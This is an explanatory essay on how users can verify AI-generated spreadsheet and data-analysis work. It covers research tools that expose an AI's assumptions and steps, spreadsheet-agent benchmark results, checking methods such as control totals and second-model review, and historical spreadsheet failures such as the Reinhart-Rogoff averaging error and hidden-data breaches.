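Some errors start with what the model assumes about the data, before it writes any code. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents two tools that display these assumptions and let users change them. Phasewise lists the assumptions about each relevant column, then shows a plan for the whole task, and then the code. Stepwise divides the task into small goals and shows the assumptions and code for one goal at a time.

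In a task about Korean dramas with only one genre, for instance, the AI treated "Unknown" as a genre. One participant noticed "Unknown" in Phasewise's summary of the column and changed the assumption.

The researchers compared both tools with a chat tool similar to ChatGPT. Eighteen people who were proficient in Python did two tasks with each. The researchers chose tasks that the AI had failed in every trial run, and told participants they were responsible for finding its mistakes. Participants said when they believed the result was correct, and an experimenter then checked it.

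In 31 of 108 tasks, the result still contained an error when the participant declared it finished. This happened 13 times with the chat tool, 10 times with Phasewise and 8 times with Stepwise. The counts favor the new tools, but the difference was far from significant (p = .606). With 36 tasks per tool, the study could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

Participants felt significantly more in control with the new tools and found checking significantly easier. Their comments suggest that the tools can make people check either more or less carefully. One person said being able to edit the assumptions made them more critical, whereas in the chat tool they would "just go with it". Another felt less need to check the final result after inspecting every step. That is reasonable if the earlier inspections were good, but the number of unfinished results people accepted shows that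 inspections often missed something.

### PISTA pauses the agent at each step

Sabouri and colleagues had eight people try an early spreadsheet agent, and two suggested that it display its formulas upfront. In April 2026 the researchers presented PISTA, an Excel agent that displays its formulas while it works.

PISTA first lists the actions it plans to take and the choices the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values. It then works through the plan and pauses whenever it changes data or formulas or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees an explanation, the formula, the range it reads and the cells it fills, so a formula that fills 500 cells appears only once. The user can ask about the step, correct it or continue. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

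Twelve graduate students and four financial analytics professionals each did one spreadsheet task with PISTA and another with a version of the same agent that lacked these features. That version edited the workbook directly and then summarized its changes.

| Average result | PISTA | Plain agent | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of subtasks completed | 0.53 | 0.50 | No test reported |
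| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 | No test reported |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 | Yes (p < .001) |
| Relevant points in participants' explanations of what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 | Yes (p = .015) |

Each task had five subtasks, so the difference in success comes to about one extra subtask in every seven sessions. The number of issues detected is also hard to interpret, because it includes issues that PISTA itself pointed out. The paper does not report how many issues there were to find, so we can't calculate a detection rate, and the two versions of the agent may have made different numbers of mistakes.

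Users' explanations of the agent's work are better evidence that PISTA helped. When asked what the agent had done and why, people who had used PISTA talked more about its steps, reasons and formulas, while those who had used the plain agent mainly pointed out errors. PISTA's users may have understood the work better, although some may have been repeating explanations they had just read on the screen.

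Of the 16 participants, 15 used the branches, 10 used the explanations, and only 6 used the formula display. Most did not use the feature that came closest to showing the calculation, even though it was next to the sheet.

Participants also rated PISTA significantly more helpful than the plain agent and felt more in control of it. One trusted it more and "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Participants completed only about half of the subtasks with either agent, so PISTA's results did little to justify the extra trust or the lighter checking. Another participant trusted PISTA more but kept checking by hand.

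Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part while an agent works, and that better ways to review finished work are not enough. A good argument for this is that a user who sees a wrong formula at the second step can correct it before later steps depend on it. She can also compare each step with what she would have done herself. Several participants said PISTA had drawn their attention to problems they would otherwise have missed.

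But the experiment doesn't establish that taking part is better than reviewing afterwards. PISTA showed people more information than the plain agent did, and showed it earlier. Separating the two effects would have required a third version that finished the task first and then displayed the same formulas, ranges and explanations. That version might have produced the same results as PISTA.

Taking part in the intermediate steps can also help users build spreadsheets that people prefer. *TableTalk* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that builds a spreadsheet in stages and suggests three possible next steps at each stage. Twenty people used it, and other spreadsheet programmers were 2.3 times more likely to prefer the results to those from an ordinary agent. That comparison measured preference, not how many errors people found.

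### Designs that make people think before accepting

Users of all these tools can accept a step without thinking about it. Designers have tried to prevent this with *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick acceptance, for example by asking users for their own answer before showing the AI's. Sabouri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that such designs made people less likely to rely on an AI when it was wrong. But people preferred the less demanding designs, even though they performed worse with them.

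A spreadsheet tool could use this idea by asking the manager what total she expects for the North region before showing her 1,850. If she wrote "about 2,500", she has a reason to open the formula. This would work only for figures she knows something about, and she would have to make an estimate even when the tool's answer is right. It would therefore suit a figure for a loan application better than a routine weekly total.

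In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, the design users liked best led to worse decisions, which is also a reason to be careful with the ratings in the other experiments. With ColDeco, WaitGPT and PISTA, people gave high ratings to features that brought little or no measured improvement in finding errors. Developers who test such a tool should therefore plant errors and count how many the users catch, as well as asking whether they liked the tool.

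### Who benefited, and at what cost

SQLucid's advantage may have been so large partly because half of its users had never used SQL and could not have read the query. Most participants in the studies by Xie and colleagues and by Kazemitabaar and colleagues could already read code, so a diagram or a list of assumptions had less to add.

But step-by-step descriptions don't help everyone who can't read code. The marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study missed many flaws even though they also read clear steps. They had to judge whether a method suited a broad business question, which requires knowing what a good analysis would include. SQLucid's users had precisely worded questions and only had to decide whether the query matched them. So the display is most promising for requests like the manager's, where she knows exactly which orders she wants.

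The displays did not consistently cost or save time:

- **SQLucid** users finished an average of 6.6 tasks in ten minutes, compared with 5.4 for DIY and 3.0 for MISP.
- **WaitGPT** users took an average of 141 seconds per task, compared with 136 seconds for code alone. They found the sorting error in about half the time, but spent 213 seconds instead of 139 on the wrongly combined values, with no gain in accuracy.
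- **Phasewise and Stepwise** made no significant difference to the time people needed. Participants talked through their work as they went, so the times are only approximate.
- **ColDeco** users ran out of time in a third of their attempts on faulty columns. The researchers did not compare times with and without helper columns.
- **PISTA** users wrote shorter prompts, but the researchers did not measure how long the pauses took.

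Most participants were students or people with programming experience, and in each of the five main comparisons they worked on data the researchers had chosen. A manager working with her own order data might notice strange intermediate results more easily. But she might also skip the display when she is busy, since nobody would have told her that the tool makes mistakes.

Unlike ColDeco, SQLucid and WaitGPT, which start from the code, *ViseGPT* (2025) generates test cases from the user's prompt and shows the results in a chart. A filter that the user asked for but the script lacks should therefore appear as a failed test. For the salary question, though, the test would pass if ViseGPT, like the script, did not interpret "currently" as excluding people on leave.

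## Are models now accurate enough that users need not check?

By mid-2026, the best AI tools handled more than 90 percent of short spreadsheet requests correctly in a widely used test, which may be about as well as people do. They were much less reliable with large workbooks. A user could reasonably accept a small, low-stakes answer without checking it. But even a very accurate model can misread a request, and checks that require no code often miss that error.

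### The case for trusting an unchecked model

People make so many errors that a model doesn't have to be perfect to do better. A person who starts with the laboratory error rate of 3.9 percent and inspects the work once still has about 1.6 percent of cells wrong. An unchecked model would be more accurate if its error rate were below 1.6 percent. At 0.5 percent, it would leave about a third as many errors and save the user the time needed to build and inspect the spreadsheet. Many people never inspect their spreadsheets, and a model would be more accurate than they are at any error rate below 3.9 percent.

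Professionals also make errors in routine work. Taktile (2026), a company that tested AI agents on borrowers' financial statements, reported a human baseline of about 89 percent of fields correct. Loan underwriters made typing errors, ignored notes in the statements and applied ambiguous guidelines inconsistently.

The error rate a model must beat depends on which people we compare it with. Powell, Baker and Lawson found errors in only 0.9 percent of formula cells in their audit of business spreadsheets, so a model would need a lower rate to beat the people who built those spreadsheets. If a mistake would be expensive, checking may be worthwhile even when the model makes fewer errors than a person.

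### What the break-even rate leaves out

The comparison counts wrong cells, but a model's errors may differ from a person's in other ways. A model has to work out from a manager's request what she means by "net" sales, which she would already know if she wrote the formula herself. The laboratory rate includes some misreadings, since the students worked from someone else's instructions, but we can't use it to estimate how often a model will misunderstand a short message at work.

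One misunderstanding can affect many cells. In the field study by Powell, Lawson and Baker, most human errors changed the affected number by less than 10 percent or not at all. By contrast, *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test of AI agents on business workbooks, describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to fill six groups of empty cells in a banking model. Claude wrote textbook formulas, such as total equity divided by shares outstanding for book value per share, but it did not follow the workbook's conventions and referred to the wrong rows. Only 4.1 percent of the required values were correct.

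A model can also give many users the same error. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, Thorne (2025) gave a range of models a version of the Wall task, a wall-pricing exercise that Panko and Sprague had used with students. Sixteen models calculated the right bids for a granite wall and a brick one. Mistral and an older version of GPT-4 both overpriced each wall by exactly £748.80, which made the brick bid 46 percent too high. The identical excess suggests a mistake in a cost that both walls share, such as labor.

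When people make separate mistakes, their figures disagree and somebody may ask why. But two contractors, one using Mistral and the other GPT-4, would have had matching bids. However, a developer that learns of a common fault can correct the model for everyone, whereas people have to unlearn a bad habit one at a time.

People also tend to delegate larger tasks to a more accurate model. Someone who would have built a budget with 25 formulas may ask a model for one with 100. If 1.6 percent of formulas are wrong, a result that depends on all 25 has about a 33 percent chance of being wrong. With 100 formulas, the chance rises to about 39 percent, even if the error rate per formula falls to 0.5 percent.

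### Accuracy on short requests

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues) collected 912 questions from online Excel forums, such as how to extract part of the text in a column. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites poor early scores of 20.0 percent for Copilot and 45.5 percent for ChatGPT Agent. By October 2025, Copilot's agent mode had reached 57.2 percent, according to Shortcut (2025), a competitor that ranked first with 59.25 percent. Google later reported 70.48 percent for Gemini in Google Sheets and said this "nears human expert ability".

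Scores are much higher on a verified set of 400 tasks. *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) reported 91.25 percent in July for an agent that uses Claude Sonnet. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* describes an agent that failed 30 of the 400 tasks. The company counts only 11 of these as real errors, including a missing dollar sign in a formula and a script that made a destructive edit. It attributes the other 19 to faults in the test or unclear requests.

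If the company is right, its agent failed on just under 3 percent of the requests. That is between the human error rates before and after an inspection, although the agent's rate is per request and the human rates are per cell. People usually ask a forum about problems they couldn't solve, so everyday requests may be easier. But both companies were promoting their own agents, and the tasks were public. Sigurðarson's team had been running the test for six months, so it had time to adapt its agent. A user with an unfamiliar workbook shouldn't expect quite the same success.

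### Accuracy on larger jobs

Harder tests give lower scores. The workbooks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* average almost 12 sheets. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) requires agents to build financial models that would take a human expert at least five hours. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists results for several kinds of professional work. Artificial Analysis tests data analysis by running each task five times.

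| Test | Best model listed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SpreadsheetBench 2*, financial modeling, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% of required cells right; 34% of tasks entirely right |
| *SpreadsheetBench 2*, finding and repairing errors, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% of required cells right; 12% of tasks entirely right |
| Artificial Analysis, data analysis, about August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 54% |
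| Vals AI, financial models, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 77% average score |
| Surge AI, questions about professional spreadsheets, late 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 38% |
| Surge AI, tax assignments, late 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 11% of attempts passed |

These figures and the human cell error rate measure different things. *SpreadsheetBench 2* compares computed values, so an early mistake can make hundreds of later cells count as wrong. The human studies counted a mistake only in the cell where it began.

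Vals AI offers a closer comparison, using workbooks that agents built from scratch. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 89 percent of the checks on formulas but only 64 percent of those on numbers. A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even when one of those cells contains a wrong value. The 11 percent failure rate on formulas is well above the human error rate of 3.9 percent, but people made those errors in small exercises, and Vals AI gives no human score for its much larger workbooks. Agents scored highest on data summaries, where errors tend to stay in one place, and lowest on buyout and valuation models, where each step depends on earlier ones.

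Errors in *SpreadsheetBench 2* were also concentrated in some workbooks. About a third of the financial modeling workbooks were entirely right, and the others had about 84 percent of the required cells right on average. These tasks required changes to more than a thousand cells on average, so almost no workbook would have been free of errors if each cell had independently had a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Users could do much less checking if they knew in advance which workbooks were correct, but the test provides no way to tell.

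Vals AI's time and cost figures support using AI models even when their work needs checking. Claude Fable 5.1 took about half an hour and cost about $16 per task. A user could spend several hours checking the draft before the total time matched that of doing the task by hand. The test did not measure how long those checks would take or how many errors they would find.

Direct comparisons with professionals would help show whether users still need to check a model's work, but only if they count errors. In GDPval, a test of work from 44 occupations, an expert ranks a model's work against a human's without knowing which is which, according to Epoch AI. A model wins when the expert prefers its work, which may still contain an error the expert didn't notice.

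Users also can't assume that a product is accurate enough because it is on sale. *Copilot dans Excel* (Grumiaux, 2026) reported on 3 December that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had admitted that AI models had not been good enough for Copilot to do real, complex work in Excel. Companies had been paying for Copilot licenses since November 2023. According to The Information's *How Microsoft's New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*, customers complained in the summer of 2025 that it was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel. Nadella's admission shows that customers had to discover Copilot's limits largely for themselves, but he was talking about earlier models, so it doesn't show that current ones are unreliable.

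### The Wall task and the problem of confidence

*Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* shows how hard it can be to judge a single workbook. The paper appeared in April 2026, but the tests date from around June 2025 and used Excel AI, an add-on to ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4o. The tool's failures are therefore out of date, though the difficulty of checking its work remains.

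In this version of the Wall task, two workers spend three eight-hour days building a 240-cubic-foot wall. They earn $10 an hour plus 20 percent for benefits, so labor costs 2 × 3 × 8 × $10 × 1.2 = $576. Lava rock costs $3 per cubic foot and brick costs $2. After adding a 30 percent profit, the contractor should bid $1,684.80 for lava rock or $1,372.80 for brick.

The researchers asked for an Excel model with cell formulas, but the tool returned the right bids as fixed numbers. It then offered to make the model "dynamic". The resulting version had a labeled cell for every input and correct formulas throughout, and the researchers said they would have congratulated a student who handed it in.

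They then tried the same problem without the instructions about formulas. The tool again returned correct fixed numbers and offered a dynamic version. This time Excel had to repair the file before opening it, and some formulas were right, some wrong and some missing. The tool had solved the problem correctly just before, so a user who checked the first file would have had little reason to expect errors in the second.

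A simpler exercise produced an error that is easier to miss. When asked to calculate a man's monthly spending on apples, the tool made up prices and quantities and entered each day's cost as a fixed number. It then added a column of formulas that multiplied the number of apples by that cost instead of by the price. The cell labeled "Total Spending" added up this column and displayed about $1,352, although the daily costs in the file add up to about $160. Because the sheet had formulas and labels, a user who only glanced at it might have thought it was correct.

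The researchers call this the "problem of confidence". Anyone can check in Excel whether a sheet contains formulas, but that doesn't show whether the formulas are right. To find out, a user can test the spreadsheet or examine its formulas. Testing requires cases with known answers, which usually don't exist for a new model because nobody has modeled the problem before. The researchers could check the bids in a minute or two because they already had correct spreadsheets. They concluded that these tools were unsuitable for novices, who could not evaluate the details.

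### Checks that rely on other evidence

A user who can't examine a formula or script still has several ways to check the result. They require different things, and some work even when the model answered directly:

| Check | What the user needs | Does it work without a formula or script? |
|---|---|---|
| Control total | The source data and a total for every group | Yes |
| Second calculation | The source data and another method or tool | Yes |
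| Test case | A small example with a known result | Poorly, because the model may use a different method next time |
| AI reviewer | A second model, the request and the first model's work | Only by calculating the answer again |
| Machine-checked proof | The code and an exact statement of what it should do | No |

A *control total* is a figure that the parts of a calculation should add up to, such as the 3,750 that the manager's six orders come to. If a model made any of the three earlier faults in the North formula for every region, the regional totals would no longer match it:

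| Fault | North total | Sum of all regions | Difference from 3,750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,550 | 3,750 | 0 |
| Leaves out 30 September | 1,850 | 3,050 | −700 |
| Leaves out refunds | 2,850 | 4,050 | +300 |
| Counts North-East orders as North | 2,950 | 4,150 | +400 |

The difference also helps her find the cause, because it matches the amount of an order in the file. In the apple spreadsheet, adding up the daily costs would also have exposed the false total. Finance professionals often build such checks into their work. In a sample task from Vals AI, the agent is told to add cells that check whether the revenue and customer totals agree.

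Evidence for control totals comes mostly from examples like these. We don't know what share of model errors control totals would catch for ordinary users. They also can't reveal that an order is missing from the source file or was entered under the wrong region.

For a *second calculation*, the manager could filter the table for North orders in the third quarter and look at the sum Excel displays below the sheet. This takes little time and no knowledge of formulas. A second calculation is harder for a forecast or a valuation, where it may require as much work as the first.

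She can also ask the model again. GPT for Work reran each of its 11 real misses ten times. In 7 cases, the agent succeeded in at least half of the new runs, so a second run would often have contradicted the wrong answer. But in 3 cases it failed all ten times. Taking the most common answer from several runs would help with occasional slips, but not with mistakes a model makes consistently.

*Test cases* can show how a saved formula behaves on an example with a known result. The manager's six orders would make a good test for a workbook of sixty thousand orders, because they include a refund, an order on the last day of the quarter and a region with a similar name. She could paste the formula into a copy with only these rows and check that it returns 2,550. Ma and colleagues grade models in a similar way, testing answers on 2,729 spreadsheets, about three for each question, so that a solution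 has to work on more than one file.

When there is no known answer to compare against, a user can change an input and check how the result changes. In the Wall task, adding a third worker should raise the labor cost by half, from $576 to $864. If the cost stays the same, the formula leaves out the number of workers, the kind of omission students often made. This test requires a working formula, so it could not be used on the tool's first answer, which contained only fixed numbers.

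Setting every input to zero or one also exposes some faults, but the wall researchers warn that passing such simple tests doesn't prove a model is accurate. A formula may pass them and still mishandle a refund or a leap year.

### A second model as reviewer

An AI reviewer can examine more formulas than most users have time to read. The repair tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* are the closest available measure of how well this works. Experts planted errors in large workbooks, and the models had to fix them without being told their location or type. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right values in half of the cells that needed changing, but fully repaired only 12 of 100 workbooks.

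The models had different strengths. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87 percent on wrong-sign errors and 40 percent on double counting, while GPT-5.2 scored 20 and 57 percent. A user might therefore catch more errors by asking a model from another company to review the work. Both models did badly on cells that displayed an error code such as `#REF!`, scoring 18 and 22 percent. A person can see those codes immediately, although repairing them may be difficult.

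These figures may underestimate how well an AI reviewer would do, because a reviewer only has to point out a suspicious formula, and a model can find an error but repair it badly. The scores also date from March 2026, and newer models would probably do better. But the test counted a repair as a failure if it damaged a correct cell, and a user who accepts all of an AI reviewer's corrections takes the same risk.

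Without a formula or script to examine, a reviewer can only judge whether an answer sounds plausible or recalculate it. Users should prefer to recalculate, and should ask a second model to do so before it sees the first answer.

### What a machine-checked proof can establish

Tests and reviewers can miss errors that appear only in unusual cases. A *machine-checked proof* can rule these out by showing mathematically that code meets a stated condition for every allowed input. A small, trusted program verifies each step of the proof. Engineers have used such proofs for critical software, including compilers and the core of an operating system.

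In the manager's case, the condition could be that the result equals the sum of all amounts, positive or negative, in rows where the region is exactly "North" and the date is from 1 July through 30 September. The formulas that return 1,850, 2,850 or 2,950 all break this condition, so no proof could exist for them. The manager would not have to read the formula or trust the model that wrote it.

She would have to understand the condition, though. It has to be in a formal language for a machine to check it, and someone who can't read code probably can't read that either. A model could translate it into ordinary words, but she would then depend on the translation. If the condition defined "sales" as positive amounts, a valid proof would confirm the formula that returns 2,850.

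A proof also applies only to the code and inputs it describes, so it can't show that the orders in the file are complete. Few people would write a condition to prove for a single sales total. For end users, proofs may be most useful when a specialist writes a condition that many people can use, such as a rule that a payroll template never pays the same employee twice in a month.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

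A second check helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose a spreadsheet has 100 errors, a user misses 40, and an AI reviewer finds half of the 100. If the reviewer is as likely to find the errors the user missed as the ones the user caught, about 20 will remain. But if it finds only errors the user caught, all 40 will remain.

A model that reviews its own work may repeat the reasoning that led to the mistake. In the banking example, a reviewer with the same general knowledge of finance might have approved the textbook formulas without checking them against the workbook's rows. Using another company's model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models learn from much of the same text. For example, Mistral and GPT-4 come from different companies but made the same wrong bids.

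A simple check can also contain the same mistake as the work it is meant to test. If the manager calculates her control total with a date filter that leaves out 30 September, she will get 3,050. That matches the sum of the faulty regional totals, so she will miss the error. She can avoid this by taking the control total from a source that doesn't depend on the same filter, such as the quarterly figure in the firm's accounting system.

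### Intentions that the user never stated

An independent check still requires information about what the user wanted. If the manager's request doesn't mention refunds, a second model could calculate 2,850 by a different method and confirm the first model's answer, even though she wanted sales after refunds. If an earlier report or the workbook shows which definition the firm uses, a model can look there, but it is still inferring what she wants.

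Designers of tests for spreadsheet agents work hard to remove ambiguity from the tasks. For *SpreadsheetBench 2*, two experts who had not written a task solved it independently. When their answers differed from the original, the team revised the task until only one solution was possible. The final instructions averaged 429 words, and those for financial modeling averaged more than 700. The scores therefore measure how well models work when someone has already settled nearly every question of interpretation, which most people don't do when they write requests.

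Even careful test designers leave some requests ambiguous. GPT for Work identified nine tasks whose requests it considered debatable, for example because they didn't specify whether a range included its endpoints. *Back to the Future* (2026), another test of spreadsheet agents, found that all six models it evaluated scored lower as requests became more abstract. None scored above 10 percent on PivotTables, which Excel's Show Changes pane doesn't cover.

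A model can reduce the uncertainty by asking questions before it starts. In the screening for the wall experiments, the researchers compared five spreadsheet tools and found that one asked many clarifying questions while two rarely asked any. Questions take time and can be annoying when the answer seems obvious, but the manager can answer "Should I subtract refunds?" in a few seconds without reading a formula.

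## What do auditors, other researchers and successors need from the record?

The manager can tell a model whether to subtract refunds, but an auditor, a skeptical researcher or the next manager may come to the figure years later and have nobody to ask whether refunds were subtracted. Their needs matter because people other than the first user of a number often find the errors in it. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's averaging mistake went undetected for about three years, while politicians in the United States and Europe cited the result, until a graduate student asked to see the workbook.

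### How Herndon got the workbook

Thomas Herndon, a student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly tried and failed to reproduce the 2010 finding that growth collapses once public debt passes 90 percent of GDP. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), his professors at first assumed he was wrong, and it took about a month of questioning to convince them that he was right.

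Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, explain why the public material was not enough. Reinhart and Rogoff had posted each country's debt and growth figures, with sources, but not the exact series, years and methods behind their averages. When asked, they sent their working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, and the critics posted their findings 11 days later. By then Reinhart and Rogoff's paper had more than 500 results on Google Scholar, and a budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed had cited it as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth.

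The workbook showed that the averaging formula covered rows 30 to 44, although the data continued to row 49, so it left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. These were the first five of the 20 countries in alphabetical order.

Nobody could have located this error from the answer alone. Herndon could see that his own figure differed from the published average, which was a good reason for suspicion. But the difference could have come from different data, different years, a different kind of average or his own mistake. With the workbook, he could compare the range in the formula with the rows beside it.

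### How much of the result came from the formula

The formula error is the famous part of the story, but it explains only a small part of the difference between the two results. This is how Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet arrived at average growth of −0.1 percent for countries with debt above 90 percent of GDP between 1946 and 2009:

| Country | Years counted | Average growth used |
|---|---|---|
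| Greece | 19 | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | 1 | −7.9% |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% |
| United States | 4 | −2.0% |
| Average of the seven countries | | −0.1% |

Correcting the range adds only Belgium, which had 25 years of high debt, with growth averaging 2.6 percent. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90 percent of GDP in this period, and Reinhart and Rogoff had separately excluded the years when Australia and Canada did. With Belgium included, average growth for the high-debt group rises to 0.3 percent.

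Herndon and colleagues calculated 2.2 percent because they also made two changes to the method. First, they restored the early postwar years that Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. New Zealand's economy had grown by between 7.7 and 11.9 percent in three of its four excluded years. Second, they gave every year the same weight, whereas Reinhart and Rogoff had given every country the same weight, so a single bad year in New Zealand, 1951, counted as much as 19 years in the United Kingdom. New Zealand's economy shrank by 7.6 percent that year, a figure someone had miscopied as −7.9 on the summary sheet.

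The critics recalculated the average with different combinations of these faults and choices:

| What the calculation contains | Average growth above 90% debt |
|---|---|
| All the data, with every year weighted equally | 2.2% |
| The formula error only | 1.9% |
| The excluded years and country weights, with a correct formula | 0.3% |
| The formula error, excluded years and country weights | 0.0% |
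| All of these and the copying mistake | −0.1% |

The formula accounts for about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage point gap, the copying mistake for about 0.1, and the disputed choices for the remaining 1.9. The formula's share ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on which of the other choices are already in the calculation.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended their weighting as conventional. The critics themselves mention an argument against weighting every year equally. Growth in one year is related to growth in the next, so 19 British years may not contain 19 times as much information as one year in New Zealand. Reinhart and Rogoff also said they had always relied more on medians than on means. When they corrected their medians and kept their own weighting, the drop in growth at debt above 90 percent of GDP shrank from 1.3 percentage points to 0.4.

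The workbook let other researchers confirm that the formula stopped short. It also let them debate the choice of years and weights, because the file showed which ones had been used. But the file didn't give reasons for those choices, and critics had to infer a possible reason for the exclusions from a remark in the paper about the postwar years. A researcher who wants others to be able to check her work therefore needs to keep the formula and a note on what she left out and why. A prompt such as "average growth by level of debt" would have provided neither, since it fits every row of the table above.

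### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers are likely to repay. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank's own inquiry blamed the loss partly on a faulty spreadsheet formula that lowered the portfolio's value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day.

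The formula was supposed to divide the change between an old rate and a new one by their average, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct result would be 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5 percent, but the spreadsheet would calculate 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8 percent. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every change and made the market look less volatile than it was. Thorne and Collins add that the bank had approved the model under pressure, maintained it by copying and pasting, and given it too few resources.

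The answer alone didn't show which step was wrong, and a low estimate of risk is plausible and may be welcome. Evidence of an error came later, from the losses. Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* reports that the head of the office described one day's loss as an eight-standard-deviation event. On the bell curve that such models often assume, this should happen once in several trillion years, so something in the estimate had to be wrong. But the article names several possible causes, including a theory that underestimates extreme events, out-of-date inputs and unchecked formulas. If the division had halved the estimate, correcting it would make the loss a four-standard-deviation event. That should still happen only about once a century, so the division could not have been the whole problem.

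The division was at least visible in the spreadsheet. Project Finance International also reports that someone in another part of the bank noticed an error in the office's risk calculation. Access to a calculation is of limited use if the people responsible for it don't act on what a colleague finds.

### What 121 public failures can tell us

Both cases are in the collection that Thorne and Collins analyzed. Of its 121 publicly reported failures, 71 were ordinary mistakes: 35 in formulas or logic, 19 in data entry, and 17 in moving or rearranging data. In 2026, for example, Sutter County in California received about $105 million in state education money instead of $25 million because one row had shifted in an Excel file. The county had a good idea of what it was owed, so it could tell from the amount alone that something was wrong, and it returned the excess.

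In other cases, people needed the files. Workers at the Sellafield nuclear plant in England falsified safety records by copying completed inspection spreadsheets and changing the batch numbers. Each sheet looked legitimate by itself, but an inspector uncovered the fraud after noticing that successive batches had suspiciously similar data. Researchers who suspected a Harvard professor of fabricating data found evidence in the internal structure of the Excel files. In 2016, an analysis of 35,175 Excel files published alongside scientific papers found that Excel had turned gene names such as SEPT1 into dates throughout the literature. This analysis was possible only because other scientists had published their files, and a paragraph copied from a chat window contains none of the kinds of evidence used in these cases.

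The collection contains only failures that became public, so it cannot show how common such failures are. This makes it especially hard to judge whether visible formulas help, because an error that people could not locate without the formula would probably never have entered the collection. The totals are also slightly uncertain, since the paper describes removing ten of 129 cases, which would leave 119.

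### The cost of keeping everything

The cases so far favor keeping the working file. But the category that rose most clearly in the collection was hidden or embedded data, where a workbook exposed information its sender could not see. There was one such case before 2010, one from 2010 to 2014, two from 2015 to 2019 and eight since 2020, raising the category's share of all cases from 6 percent in the earliest period to 19 percent in the latest. We should be careful about reading a trend into these numbers because they are small and a separate search added 28 cases from 2024 to 2026, but the harm in individual cases is much less doubtful.

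The worst began in 2022, when hidden rows in a spreadsheet from Britain's Ministry of Defence exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants. A court order kept the press from reporting the breach for nearly two years, while the government secretly resettled people it judged to be in danger. The breach didn't require a formula error, and neither did one in 2023, when Northern Ireland's police answered a freedom-of-information request with a workbook whose extra tab listed the names, ranks and locations of all 10,799 officers and staff.

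PivotTables carry a similar risk, because the file can keep a copy of the source data even when the sheet displays only totals. Blackpool Teaching Hospitals published spreadsheets whose hidden copies held the personal data of thousands of staff, and left them online for ten months. The regulator fined the trust £185,000. A user who asks Copilot for a summary and gets a PivotTable may therefore send colleagues the source data as well.

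Thorne and Collins recommend releasing a PDF or a plain table of values instead of the original workbook. This would have prevented several of these breaches, but it also removes every formula. If Herndon had received only a PDF of Reinhart and Rogoff's averages, he could not have found the formula range that was too short. An organization can give the public the PDF or table and keep the workbook, with restricted access, for auditors and successors. If outside researchers need to check the method, it can share the formulas or script with the personal data removed, or with a few invented records. Reinhart and Rogoff could share their whole file more safely because it contained national statistics, not personal data.

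An employee who pastes staff records into a prompt and saves the conversation as documentation has made another copy of the records, possibly somewhere her employer doesn't monitor. European and British data protection law requires organizations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, so saving every prompt is a poor general rule.

Old files also preserve old errors. An error in the spreadsheet that specified ventilation for a children's hospital in Edinburgh went unnoticed for eight years. The authorities then judged the finished building unsafe to open, and the repairs cost £16 million. In South Africa, a hard-coded value in an actuary's spreadsheet system reportedly led a pension fund to overpay departing members for several years. A formula is easier to check than a repeated prompt because it stays the same, but this also means it will repeat a mistake until somebody changes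 it. Keeping a file is therefore useful only if somebody is responsible for reviewing it.

### When nobody ever understood the workbook

A successor needs to know why the workbook does what it does. At the Hobart Cup, that knowledge was lost when experienced staff left. Thorne and Collins argue that AI could make this worse, because there may be no such knowledge to begin with. If a model writes the formulas and the user accepts them without working out what they do, no one has any knowledge to pass on.

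This would make an auditor's work harder too. Powell, Lawson and Baker relied on the people who had built the spreadsheets to tell them which suspicious cells were errors. Suppose an auditor asks a manager why her workbook counts refunds in one column and ignores them in another, and the manager replies that Copilot wrote it. The auditor still doesn't know whether the difference is deliberate. The auditor could ask Copilot, but unless someone had recorded the reason, its answer would be a guess based on the file.

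Thorne and Collins also expect AI to change the pattern of errors. AI may reduce typing slips but repeat a wrong formula everywhere the user applies it. These errors are harder to spot by comparing neighboring cells, because the cells all match.

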